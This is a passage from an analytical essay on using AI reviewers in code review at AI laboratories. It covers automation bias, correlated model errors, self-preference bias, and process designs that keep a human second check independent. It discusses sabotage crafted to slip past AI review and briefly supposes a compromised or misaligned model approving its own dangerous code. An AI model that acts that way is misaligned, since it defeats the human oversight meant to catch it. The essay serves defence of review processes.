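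Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased reviewers' search for defects. But some defects may have been easy for both GPT-4 and people to find, and the rest hard for both. It seems more likely that reviewers searched less, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The equal medians hide a lot of uncertainty too. Tufano and colleagues estimated how much a GPT-4 review changed the odds of finding a planted defect (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). On a logarithmic scale, the estimate was −0.004 with a standard error of 0.351, so the 95 per cent range for the change in the odds is

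exp(−0.004 ± 1.96 × 0.351) ≈ 0.50 to 1.98 times

If unaided reviewers find a defect half the time, reviewers with GPT-4's help could find it anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. Tufano and colleagues warn that it may have been too small.

### What better models would change

The GPT-4 results are now mostly out of date. The researchers gave ChatGPT a program and a one-sentence prompt. Current AI reviewers can search a whole codebase and check their findings before posting them, so they would probably identify many more of the planted defects.

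The condition with the complete review remains more relevant, because it simulated a tool that finds every planted defect. Developers kept all of its findings, so their final reviews usually named all the planted defects. That is a big improvement on 50 per cent, and better models may well achieve much of that improvement for ordinary bugs.

But the complete review didn't save time. Developers who had it took 15 minutes longer on average than unaided reviewers, although the difference was not statistically significant. They spent about 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. Tufano and colleagues think the extra time went on understanding the supplied comments and checking them against the code. A more accurate model doesn't remove this work, because reviewers still have to check each comment to know whether it is right.

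These developers had no track record by which to judge the tool. After months of correct comments, they would probably trust it more, check less and finish sooner. Sixty-eight per cent of developers told Newman and colleagues that AI had made their reviewing faster, and some of them may have been checking less for this reason. When the review is a security control, however, the second reviewer would be saving time by skipping some of the checking they are there to do.

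The experiment did not test the case that should worry a secure laboratory most, in which a tool is nearly always right but misses one serious problem. GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted defects, so developers had good reason to keep looking, and the complete review already listed every planted defect.

The setting was also far from a secure research environment. The longest program had 528 lines, and developers reviewed whole programs by strangers rather than colleagues' changes to code they knew. Three of the 29 had never taken part in code review. None of the planted defects was malicious or disguised to look harmless. A reviewer looking for sabotage might be more suspicious of a clean AI review, but sabotage would also be much harder to find than these defects.

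### Why a model's review might narrow the search

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for what it missed. In code review, it can lead a reviewer to accept an incorrect comment or fix, or to overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The second mistake is more dangerous when the reviewer is the last check on a hidden attack, since the tool may well have failed to flag the malicious line.

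Relying on a tool is often reasonable. If it has caught nearly all the bugs of a certain kind for a year, a reviewer with ten minutes should probably spend them on something else. This reasoning fails when an attacker has chosen the change, because the tool's record comes from ordinary code.

A fluent but wrong answer can also be hard to notice. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues that a reviewer can often catch another programmer's mistake by thinking differently, whereas a model's code looks plausible even when it is faulty. A model's review probably also looks plausible when it is wrong.

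In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46 per cent of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The survey did not check whether those reviews had missed anything, and the figure would leave out people who rely on AI without worrying. Developers reported helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or badly presented comments, but none for overreliance.

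Reviewers may also be dividing the work deliberately. Seventy-one per cent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI now dealt with the details. This division is sensible for most software, but an attack can consist of a single detail, like the edited checkpoint path in the earlier example.

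### What later experiments tested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the key comparison, in which some reviewers get AI comments or summaries, others get none, and researchers count the planted defects each group finds. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), published in October, still relies on Tufano and colleagues when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) asks researchers to compare review by people, by AI and by both together. In the WirelessCar trial, Aðalsteinsson and colleagues gave reviewers AI summaries but measured which version developers preferred. The focusing effect therefore remains a plausible finding from one small experiment.

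Several experiments have tested related questions. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change that included a proposed revision, and to accept or reject the revision. Some of the revisions were wrong. The researchers also varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no clear effect.

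This suggests that people rely on an answer they are given when the code is hard to follow, regardless of its source. If so, automation bias in code review may be partly a general tendency to defer to the first opinion given. Code near model weights is often complex, so a second reviewer there may be especially likely to accept a bad suggestion. The experiment did not test whether a suggestion distracts people from problems elsewhere in the change.

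Earlier comments can also help. *Primers or Reminders?*, by Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, tested whether seeing other reviewers' comments biased 85 developers. According to Tufano and colleagues, the study showed that existing comments can help reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI comment about one unsafe file path might similarly prompt a reviewer to look for others.

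*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to test how people read code they believe a model wrote. Thirty-two practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60 per cent longer for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues used as a measure of thoroughness, was about the same with or without the label.

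So people did not seem to read supposedly AI-written code carelessly. But the researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found, and nobody saw AI review comments, so the study can't show how people read code that a model has already checked. Its result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, since someone can look at a passage for longer and still make the same decision about it.

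A randomised trial at Meta found that reviewers can also check AI output quite diligently. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that writes a patch to address a reviewer's comment, so that the author can fix the problem faster. When the tool also showed the patches to reviewers, in October and November 2024, reviews took longer. Engineers said they felt compelled to check each patch before accepting the change. Meta withdrew the tool, then tested a version that kept the patches collapsed unless the reviewer opened them, and the slowdown disappeared.

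In this trial, the reviewer had read the code and commented on it before the model proposed a patch. Still, the trial supports the finding by Tufano and colleagues that checking a model's output takes time. It also shows that a company can recover that time by hiding the output. Meta judged the version that hid the output safe because it didn't slow reviews down. In a secure environment, the same design could let AI-written code into a change without the second reviewer reading it, unless accepting a patch triggered another review.

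### Tired reviewers miss things anyway

Reviewers without AI help also miss defects, so it would be unfair to compare a reviewer who has AI help with an ideal one who reads every line. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, experienced developers working without AI on programs of a few hundred lines missed half of the planted defects. Only 12 of 48 reviews across the unaided and GPT-4 conditions found them all. These developers knew they were in a study, but in ordinary work people approve about half of all changes without a comment, as He and colleagues found.

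At the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 56 per cent of reviewers also said that code review drained them more than it had before AI began writing code, while 24 per cent disagreed. Fifty-three per cent said they had less patience and focus for it, and 35 per cent said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. One interviewee said he had suddenly lost the patience to read line by line.

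A model doesn't get tired in this way, so its hundredth review of the day can be as thorough as its first, and it might leave the human reviewer with more energy for the remaining problems. Something like this may have happened at Vercel, where reviewers raised security concerns more often once routine changes had left their queue. For ordinary bugs, this is a persuasive answer to the worry about automation bias, because if a good tool catches most of them, the team will usually be better off even if its reviewers search less than before.

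It is less persuasive for a change that an attacker has written to get past the tool. The model's stamina doesn't help if it has missed the dangerous line, so only the reviewer's own search counts. Suppose he would have spotted the line half the time without AI and spots it a fifth of the time after reading a clean AI review. The tool has then made him worse at catching this attack, even if it has greatly reduced the number of bugs in the company's code. (The chance that both miss the same problem also depends on how similar their blind spots are.)

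The reply also assumes that the tool relieves fatigue, but long AI comments take effort to read. A tired person is probably more likely to accept a model's conclusion without checking it, so fatigue may well strengthen automation bias. No experiment seems to have tested this with code reviewers.

### Who feels responsible for the approval

People may check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt responsible for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned personal standards, integrity, pride and reputation. The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six people, who reviewed code together for an hour and discussed ChatGPT's reviews for another hour.

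When colleagues reviewed the code, they shared responsibility for it. One participant said if he approved something, he was "also on the line". The model's review did not have this effect. Another participant said he would be the only person responsible if a model reviewed his code, because nobody can hold the model accountable. A third expected less accountability overall, since no one's reputation was at stake.

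An author might take more care if they feel solely responsible, or less if they no longer have to impress a colleague. We can't tell which effect is stronger from the focus groups, which recorded what people said about ChatGPT in early 2024, mostly from the author's point of view. The model also replaced the human reviewer in these sessions, whereas under a two-person rule a human still approves the change after the model has commented.

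The interviews by Newman and colleagues come closer to that situation. One developer said that AI lets both sides distance themselves from the code. The reviewer can attribute a complaint to the AI, and the author can say they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way. This makes criticism easier to give and to receive, but it could also mean that neither of the two people on record for a change can explain it.

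Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, found that engineers had to manage their emotions less when feedback came from a model. The 20 engineers in the study said that clear, concise and neutral feedback took less effort to process, and they seemed more inclined to adopt it. This is useful when the feedback is right, but the same qualities could make people less likely to question it when it is wrong.

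AI output can also increase a reviewer's sense of responsibility. The Meta engineers felt they had to check patches that AI wrote in response to their comments. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he or she avoided running an AI review on a colleague's change, because it would mean having to verify all of the output. Both cases involve output that the reviewer prompts. People may feel less responsible for a review that a bot posts automatically, but these accounts are too few to establish a difference.

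Authors can also draw the wrong conclusion. One interviewee said that when people see a review from an agent, they assume no human has looked at the change. Some reviewers now add a note saying they have read the code themselves.

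## Does the second check stay independent when a model prepares it?

A reviewer who notes that he has read the code gives information that the approval record lacks, since the record shows only that a second person clicked a button. The record also doesn't show how independent his check was, meaning how well it could have worked if the first check had failed or been compromised by an attacker.

Independence can mean four different things here:

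- Someone other than the author makes the decision.
- That person has different information, because he finds out what the change does from the code and the systems around it, and not just from the author's account.
- He has different blind spots, so he tends to catch what the first check tends to miss.
- The author has no control over the second check, including the approver's account, the tools he relies on and the instructions those tools follow.

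A review can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Two colleagues who learned the code from the same mentor are different people but may overlook the same things. A script that the security team maintains is outside the author's control but isn't a person.

Research on models that review other models' work mostly concerns information and blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, classifies reviews by whether the reviewing model has seen the conversation that produced the work, has reviewed the work before, is subordinate to the author, or is a different model from the author. These categories suit reviews for honest mistakes, but they leave out who controls the review, which matters when the author wants a bad change to pass.

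### Testing the five uses of an AI reviewer

The five uses described earlier affect independence in different ways.

| Use | Different person? | Different information? | Different blind spots? | Control the author lacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before submission | Yes | Yes, if the colleague still reads the code | Yes | Yes, through the colleague's own review |
| Summary | Yes | Only if he also reads the code | Not for anything the summary omits | Less, if the summary draws on the author's description |
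| Flag | Yes | Yes, if he reads the unflagged lines too | Less, if he searches those lines less | Yes, if he does not treat silence as approval |
| Ranking | Only for changes that a person still reads | Less for changes that he skims because they rank low | Less for those same changes | Depends on who sets the ranking rules |
| Approval | No | Partly, because the model reads the code itself | Perhaps, if a different model wrote the code | Depends on who can edit the policy and use the account |

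Running the AI tool before submission affects the second check's independence least, but it can still weaken the colleague's review if he knows that everyone runs the tool and assumes it has caught the details.

A summary can leave the second approver with no information of his own, even though he is a different person from the author. Good judgement would not have helped him in the checkpoint example, because the summary left out the line he needed to judge. If the model based its summary partly on the author's description, he may just be confirming her account.

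It isn't clear how much an author's account misleads the model itself. When Song withheld the original request and showed the reviewing models only the finished work, the two weaker models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, while the strongest model's barely changed. Song did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce.

Flags give the colleague information he might not have found, but he may concentrate on the flagged lines, as Tufano and colleagues suspected. Ranking whole changes has a similar effect.

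Automatic approval removes the second person, as explained earlier, although the model may still have information and blind spots of its own.

Control is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A code author may be able to influence an AI reviewer, or test drafts against it, before anyone else sees the result. The second approver then adds protection only to the extent that they examine more than what the tool gave them.

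### When help makes a bad change more likely to pass

Suppose an AI reviewer reads every change first, and a colleague then reviews it with the tool's findings in front of him. If the team always stops the changes that the tool correctly flags, a bad change passes only when both reviewers miss it. The chance of that is

P = m × h

Here m is the model's miss rate, and h is the colleague's miss rate on the bad changes that the model missed. The formula is the standard rule for the probability that two events both happen. It holds even if the two reviewers don't fail independently, because any tendency to miss the same changes makes h larger.

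Compare this with a colleague who works without AI and misses 30 per cent of bad changes. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

| Model's miss rate, m | Colleague's miss rate on what is left, h | Bad changes that pass, P | Compared with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | Better |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 24% | Better |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 30% | The same |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 48% | Worse |

If the model misses only 20 per cent, the team is better off even if the colleague approves everything the model lets through. If the model misses 80 per cent, the result depends on h, the share of those misses that the colleague also approves. The break-even value of h is 0.3 / m, which is 0.375 when m is 0.8.

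An extra check can do harm only if the colleague then searches less carefully than before. Suppose he would miss 30 of 100 bad changes on his own, and the model flags 20 of the 100. If his misses are spread evenly, 6 of them are among the 20 flagged. As long as he searches just as carefully, the team now stops those 6, and 24 bad changes pass instead of 30.

But if he relies on the model and misses 60 per cent of the other 80, 48 pass. He avoids 6 misses by using the tool but makes 24 new ones, a net increase of 18.

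The tool might also flag only problems that he would have caught anyway. All 30 of his misses would then be among the remaining 80, so h would be 0.375 even if he stayed just as attentive. As a second check, the tool helps only by catching problems he would have missed, so here it would add no protection, and any loss of attention would make things worse.

The assumption that teams always stop flagged changes is generous. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, found that review agents designed to identify every hidden issue can bury the real ones among spurious findings, and people who see many false alarms may dismiss a true one. If d is the share of correct flags that the team dismisses, then

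P = m × h + (1 − m) × d

When m is 0.2 and h is 1, dismissing one correct flag in eight brings P back up to 30 per cent.

Published miss rates are often nearer the bad end of the table. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 100 real pull requests, and none detected more than 31 per cent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. That suggests an m of about 0.7 or higher for individual issues, although a model can catch a bad change with several issues by correctly flagging just one of them. The benchmark includes only problems that people had already caught, so it doesn't measure how often the models find problems that people miss, which is what would make them useful as a second check.

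### Why sabotage may have a different miss rate

A team usually measures m on accidental bugs. These resemble the many bugs that models have already seen, and nobody has selected them for being hard to notice. A saboteur can consider many changes that would serve his purpose and submit the one that looks most routine. A tool that misses 20 per cent of accidental bugs might therefore miss 80 per cent of deliberate attacks.

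Suppose that is so, and that h is 0.6 for both. Out of 1,000 accidental bugs, 120 now pass instead of 300. The team will notice this improvement and probably trust the tool more. But the chance that a single act of sabotage passes has risen from 30 to 48 per cent, and the team couldn't detect that from its bug statistics.

An unaided colleague would probably also miss more sabotage than accidents. If the colleague would have missed 60 per cent of attacks, the break-even h at m = 0.8 rises to 0.75, and the same tool helps slightly. To know which case applies, a laboratory would need miss rates for sabotage with and without the tool, which ordinary bug benchmarks don't provide.

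### Do different models miss the same things?

Much of the evidence on shared blind spots comes from multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

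Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when different companies had built them. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Code review can benefit more than a vote from having one model that is right, because one correct flag is enough to stop a change. However, the team must also deal with every model's false alarms.

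The choice of models matters too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. Across four pairs on difficult science questions, the rate ranged from about 2 to 47 per cent.

Failures in model-written programs show similar overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models solve 224 problems. On average, about 66 per cent of the pairs of programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72 per cent.

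They also ran programs together and took the majority result. Using five programs from a mix of models gave 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with only 24 per cent for five programs from the same model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of human programmers. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different companies' tools or different programming languages did not eliminate these shared failures. A majority vote of three programs still cut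 the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so checks can be well worth having even when they are only partly independent.

These experiments all test how models answer questions or write code. A model that makes a mistake when writing may still recognise it when reviewing, so experiments on reviewing are better evidence.

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. In the main comparison, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7 per cent of the 150 errors, while two separate Claude reviews found 42.7 per cent.

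The counts also fit the formula above, with GPT-5.4 in place of the colleague. Claude missed 94 errors, so m was 0.63. GPT-5.4 missed 57 per cent of all the errors, but 69 per cent of those that Claude had missed. The chance that both missed an error was therefore

0.63 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43

If their misses had been independent, it would have been 0.36. The second model clearly helped, but less than expected from its overall miss rate.

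This experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. The main comparison also used one of the best-performing combinations of runs. Song could not check the Claude records against the model's raw output and relied on software to match findings to errors. Claude planted the errors on request, so they may not be mistakes it would make without noticing.

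For code alone, the advantage of using a different model largely disappeared. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, found 40 per cent of the errors in code and Claude found 37 per cent, but Claude raised fewer findings that matched no planted error. Claude scored slightly higher on F1, which combines the two measures (40.7 against 37.2).

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested code review on errors that the models had made themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running the code and returned each program either unchanged or corrected.

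| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Passing before review | Passing after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, which could reflect either different blind spots or greater ability. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, and broke more working programs. Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that a different model is automatically a better second check.

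### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own code could also be too lenient, a separate problem from sharing the author's blind spots. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for real software problems and rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10, then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked.

When the model rated its own patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated patches later in the conversation in which it had written them, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in a single response. The model's main error was to rate faulty patches too highly.

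Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written the code had little effect. The bias came from judging the code in the same conversation where the model wrote it, so reviewing in a fresh session is an easy and fairly effective remedy. A team that tests its AI reviewer only on other people's code could miss the problem.

Whether models favour their own code in a fresh session is less certain. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested this by giving models pairs of short Python programs, without saying who wrote them, and asking which was better. It found clear self-preference in one of four pairings. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75 per cent of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's 63 and 64 per cent of the time. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and standardised the names and formatting,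 so Claude seems to have chosen well-documented code regardless of who wrote it.

In contrast, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference on both code and medical questions in a test of 12 models that graded answers against a list of criteria. The effect on code was particularly strong when the grading model recognised the output as its own.

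Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model's high ratings of its own work may be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends comparing a judge's scores with a trusted assessment of quality. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), models favour their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they are bad at, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduces the problem. This is only partly reassuring for security review, because a model that wrote a dangerous line without understanding the danger may well approve it for the same reason.

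### One model family on both sides of the review

These findings matter most where models from one family write the code, review it and advise the person who approves it. Help Net Security describes a case at Anthropic in which a product manager asked about confusing documentation and Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct it. Claude's Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening.

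This seems a reasonable way to correct a help page. In a similar process for code that runs near model weights, the colleague who reads the change might be the only check from outside the model family. If he reads only a Claude summary of code that Claude wrote, the code and the selection of what he learns about it both come from the same model family.

Running the reviewer in a fresh session should prevent most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but the reviewer still has the same training as the coding agent, and any ambiguity in their shared instructions remains. Suppose a team's rules say that checkpoints must stay on "approved storage", and the coding agent wrongly assumes that this includes the shared folder. A second copy of the model may well read the phrase the same way and report that the change follows the rules. Someone who knows which folders the security team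 has approved would object.

A model from another company would probably share fewer of the first model's mistakes, but Song's figures suggest that it would still share many. A human reviewer may differ more from the first model. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI and human reviews often focus on different aspects of the code, which suggests that they could complement each other. The team loses that benefit if the person checks only what the model has flagged.

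If the model is compromised or misaligned, asking it to review its own work does not add a second party. The colleague then needs to be able to notice problems without the model's help.

### A colleague may be the weaker check

Human review is arguably less independent than review by a model. A model reads every line of a tedious change without tiring, and it has no loyalty to a colleague. A human reviewer may like the author, need her approval for his own next change, or want to avoid an awkward conversation. An insider may find it easier to exploit a colleague's goodwill than to deceive a good tool.

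People also share blind spots. In the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated, 27 programmers at two universities worked without communicating, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

The formula supports this argument when human review is a formality. Suppose a colleague approves nearly everything and misses 90 per cent of bad changes. Even a poor tool that misses 80 per cent would help, because P could not exceed 80 per cent even if the colleague stopped reading the changes. The silent approvals that He and colleagues recorded suggest that some teams may well be in this position.

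This is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer, but a much weaker reason for the colleague to stop doing his own review. A model can read every line and still miss errors. Given the same instructions in three separate runs, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors in Song's test, although the automatic scoring may account for some of the difference. Repeat reviews in the same session had the lowest overall score of any arrangement Song tested.

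A colleague may also know things that aren't in the repository, such as that the author has never worked on checkpoints or that nobody on the team had mentioned a full disk. The familiarity that makes him reluctant to challenge her can also help him see that a change is out of character.

An inattentive reviewer endangers only the changes sent to him, but if a company uses the same model to review everything, a blind spot in that model affects every team's code at once. An attacker who finds the blind spot can exploit it wherever human reviewers have come to rely on the tool.

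## How can a laboratory speed up approval and keep the second reviewer independent?

A laboratory can remove much of the wait for approval without letting a model influence what the second reviewer notices. The easiest measures improve the change before he opens it or make him available sooner. The choices are harder for sensitive changes that he and an AI reviewer both read.

Few of these measures have direct experimental support. The best evidence for those that are easiest to adopt is a survey of what developers found helpful. The others are supported mostly by arithmetic and by reasoning about what an attacker could do.

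### Before the reviewer opens the change

Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen others use, and which two had helped most with code review.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change before submitting it, by hand or with a tool | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
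| Authors ask for review only when a change is ready, for example once it passes its tests | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

The ranking is based on opinions rather than measured effects, and it favours common strategies because people are unlikely to vote for one they have never tried. Size limits ranked well below the check before submission, but far fewer developers had tried them.

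The best first step is for authors to check their own code with AI, because this can save a round of review and barely affects the second reviewer's reading. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks everyone to run the team's review agent before submitting, then asks the AI the same question himself to see whether they did. A laboratory could instead have the tool attach a record that it ran. That record should probably leave out the findings so that they don't influence what the reviewer looks for.

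A statement of purpose takes the author a few minutes to write. In the earlier checkpoint example, the reviewer could ask why each edited line is needed to "speed up data loading", and would find no good reason for the new checkpoint path. But an attacker writes her own statement and can invent a reason. A script should therefore list every place the job reads from, writes to or connects to, because she can't choose the wording of that list.

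Smaller changes are quicker to read and may also attract a reviewer sooner. A developer at WirelessCar told Aðalsteinsson and colleagues that a change can be so big that people "don't dare to pick it up". In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60 per cent of respondents said overly large changes had become more common since AI began writing code, while 13 per cent said they had become less common.

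Splitting a change can delay approval and make a leak harder to spot. If the author submits four parts one after another and each waits 90 minutes, she waits six hours, so she should submit them together where she can. An attacker can also spread a leak across several harmless-looking parts, so one reviewer should see the whole series, along with a list of what the parts do in combination.

### Reserve the reviewer's time

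If the second reviewer is usually busy with something else, reserved time will probably shorten the wait more than any AI tool. Suppose he reviews at fixed times, T minutes apart, and changes arrive at random. The average wait before he opens one is

T / 2

If the second reviewer holds a session every two hours, a request waits 60 minutes on average. Hourly sessions cut the average wait to 30 minutes but interrupt the reviewer's own work more often. One WirelessCar developer estimated that even a three-minute interruption leads to 20 minutes of lost time. At that rate, the reviewer would lose 80 minutes a day with four sessions and 160 with eight, in addition to the time spent reading.

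A rota spreads this burden. If five people are eligible, each can be on duty one day a week and do little else that day, so a change waits only while the reviewer finishes earlier ones. A rota can also make the review more independent, because the author no longer chooses who reads her code. But an insider who knows the rota can wait for a friend's turn, so it would be safer to have two people on duty and let software pick one at random. A laboratory with very few eligible reviewers may first have to train and vet more.

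I base this mostly on arithmetic, but I would still try it before buying a tool because it doesn't depend on how well a model reads code.

### Approve a job once and let its settings vary

Many research changes alter only a few numbers. A laboratory can have people review a job template that fixes the code and lists the settings a researcher may change, with limits for each. The template might let a researcher choose a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.001 and one of four approved datasets, but not the folder where the job saves checkpoints. The scheduler accepts any run within the limits and sends everything else for review.

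Meta does something similar when RADAR accepts the output of a transformation that engineers have already vetted. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OPA Auto Approve* describes another version for changes to cloud infrastructure. A program called Open Policy Agent checks each planned change against written rules and posts the result on the pull request. The ministry hopes automatic approval will reduce the time spent on reviews, but it calls the service a work in progress and reports no measured time savings.

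The potential saving is large for the researcher who needs an hour for each experiment and then waits 215 minutes for approval. If templates cover a share p of her experiments, the average time for each, in minutes, is

60 + (1 − p) × 215

Without templates, she completes about 1.7 experiments in an eight-hour day. If templates cover three-quarters of her work, each experiment takes about 114 minutes on average and she completes 4.2 a day. If they cover nine-tenths, she completes 5.9.

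Reviewing a template should take much longer than reviewing one change, because the reviewers have to consider every combination it allows. If two people spend three hours each on the review, and each ordinary change takes 20 minutes to read, as in the earlier example, the template starts to save time after 18 runs.

Limits on each setting aren't always enough. In RAND's example, a function returns one weight by its position. Its only input would be a whole number, so a researcher could extract many weights over repeated runs while keeping every run within the limits. The laboratory also needs to cap the number of runs and the amount of output, much as Meta caps the number of changes each agent runbook can make per day. No setting should accept code or a file path of the researcher's choosing, because either would let the researcher bypass the review.

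Templates work better for sweeps over known settings than for new ideas. A researcher who rewrites the loss function every hour will still need either review or an environment that limits what can leave it.

### Who should read a sensitive change first?

The second reviewer can see the AI reviewer's findings either before reading the code or after recording a verdict. Seeing them first helps the reviewer understand the code faster, while seeing them afterwards means the record includes at least one review that the AI did not influence.

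Some developers in the WirelessCar trial saw a danger in getting the AI review before doing their own. One said they might get "a bit colored" by the suggestions and miss something else while concentrating on them. This developer proposed having the AI summarise the code, looking for issues without its help, and then asking it whether there were any more. For a sensitive change, the reviewer should also look for issues before reading the summary, because the summary can omit the line that matters.

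No code review experiment seems to have compared reading the AI's review first with reading the code first. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues suggests that starting with the AI's review can narrow the reviewer's search, but it doesn't show that reading the code first prevents this.

Pathology offers some evidence on what happens after an independent first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimates, which the researchers compared with the estimates they made after seeing an AI's recommendation. The measure was the weight on advice:

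w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight in the experiment was 0.51, so people typically moved about halfway to the AI's estimate even after making their own.

Moving halfway toward the model's estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since the average of two estimates is often better than either. But it means a first verdict does not protect the final one from the model's influence. In code review, the danger is that a reviewer has a concern about a checkpoint path, sees that the AI found nothing, and drops it. A sensible rule would let the AI review add concerns but not remove any. The reviewer could withdraw a concern only after getting an answer from the code's author or checking the code again, and the record would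 keep both verdicts.

A reviewer can also write down a number without searching the code thoroughly. If he knows that an AI review will follow, he may skim and rely on the tool to catch what he misses. Asking him to list what the job reads and writes, and to say whether he approves, would make skimming harder.

Reading first without help takes longer. Take the earlier queue, in which five changes arrive an hour, and assume that a first reading plus a check of the AI's findings takes 15 minutes. (That figure is a guess.)

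| How the reviewer works | Average time per change | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 10 min | 60 min |
| AI review first, for every change | 8 min 20 s | 27 min |
| Own verdict first for one change in five, AI review first for the rest | 9 min 40 s | about 50 min |
| Own verdict first, for every change | 15 min | The queue grows without limit |

The laboratory can therefore use the second order for a minority of changes, such as those to the interface in front of the weights, job templates and access rules. In the earlier sabotage example, relying on the tool raised the share of attacks that passed from 24 to 48 per cent. If the second order avoids even part of that increase, it easily justifies a few extra minutes on these changes.

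The tool has to let the second reviewer record his verdict before he sees its findings. Anthropic offers a manual setting in which the review starts only when someone requests it, so he could request it after recording his verdict, but he would then wait 20 minutes on average for the findings. A laboratory that runs its own tool could start the review at submission and hide the findings until he has recorded his verdict.

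### Control the rules that the tool follows

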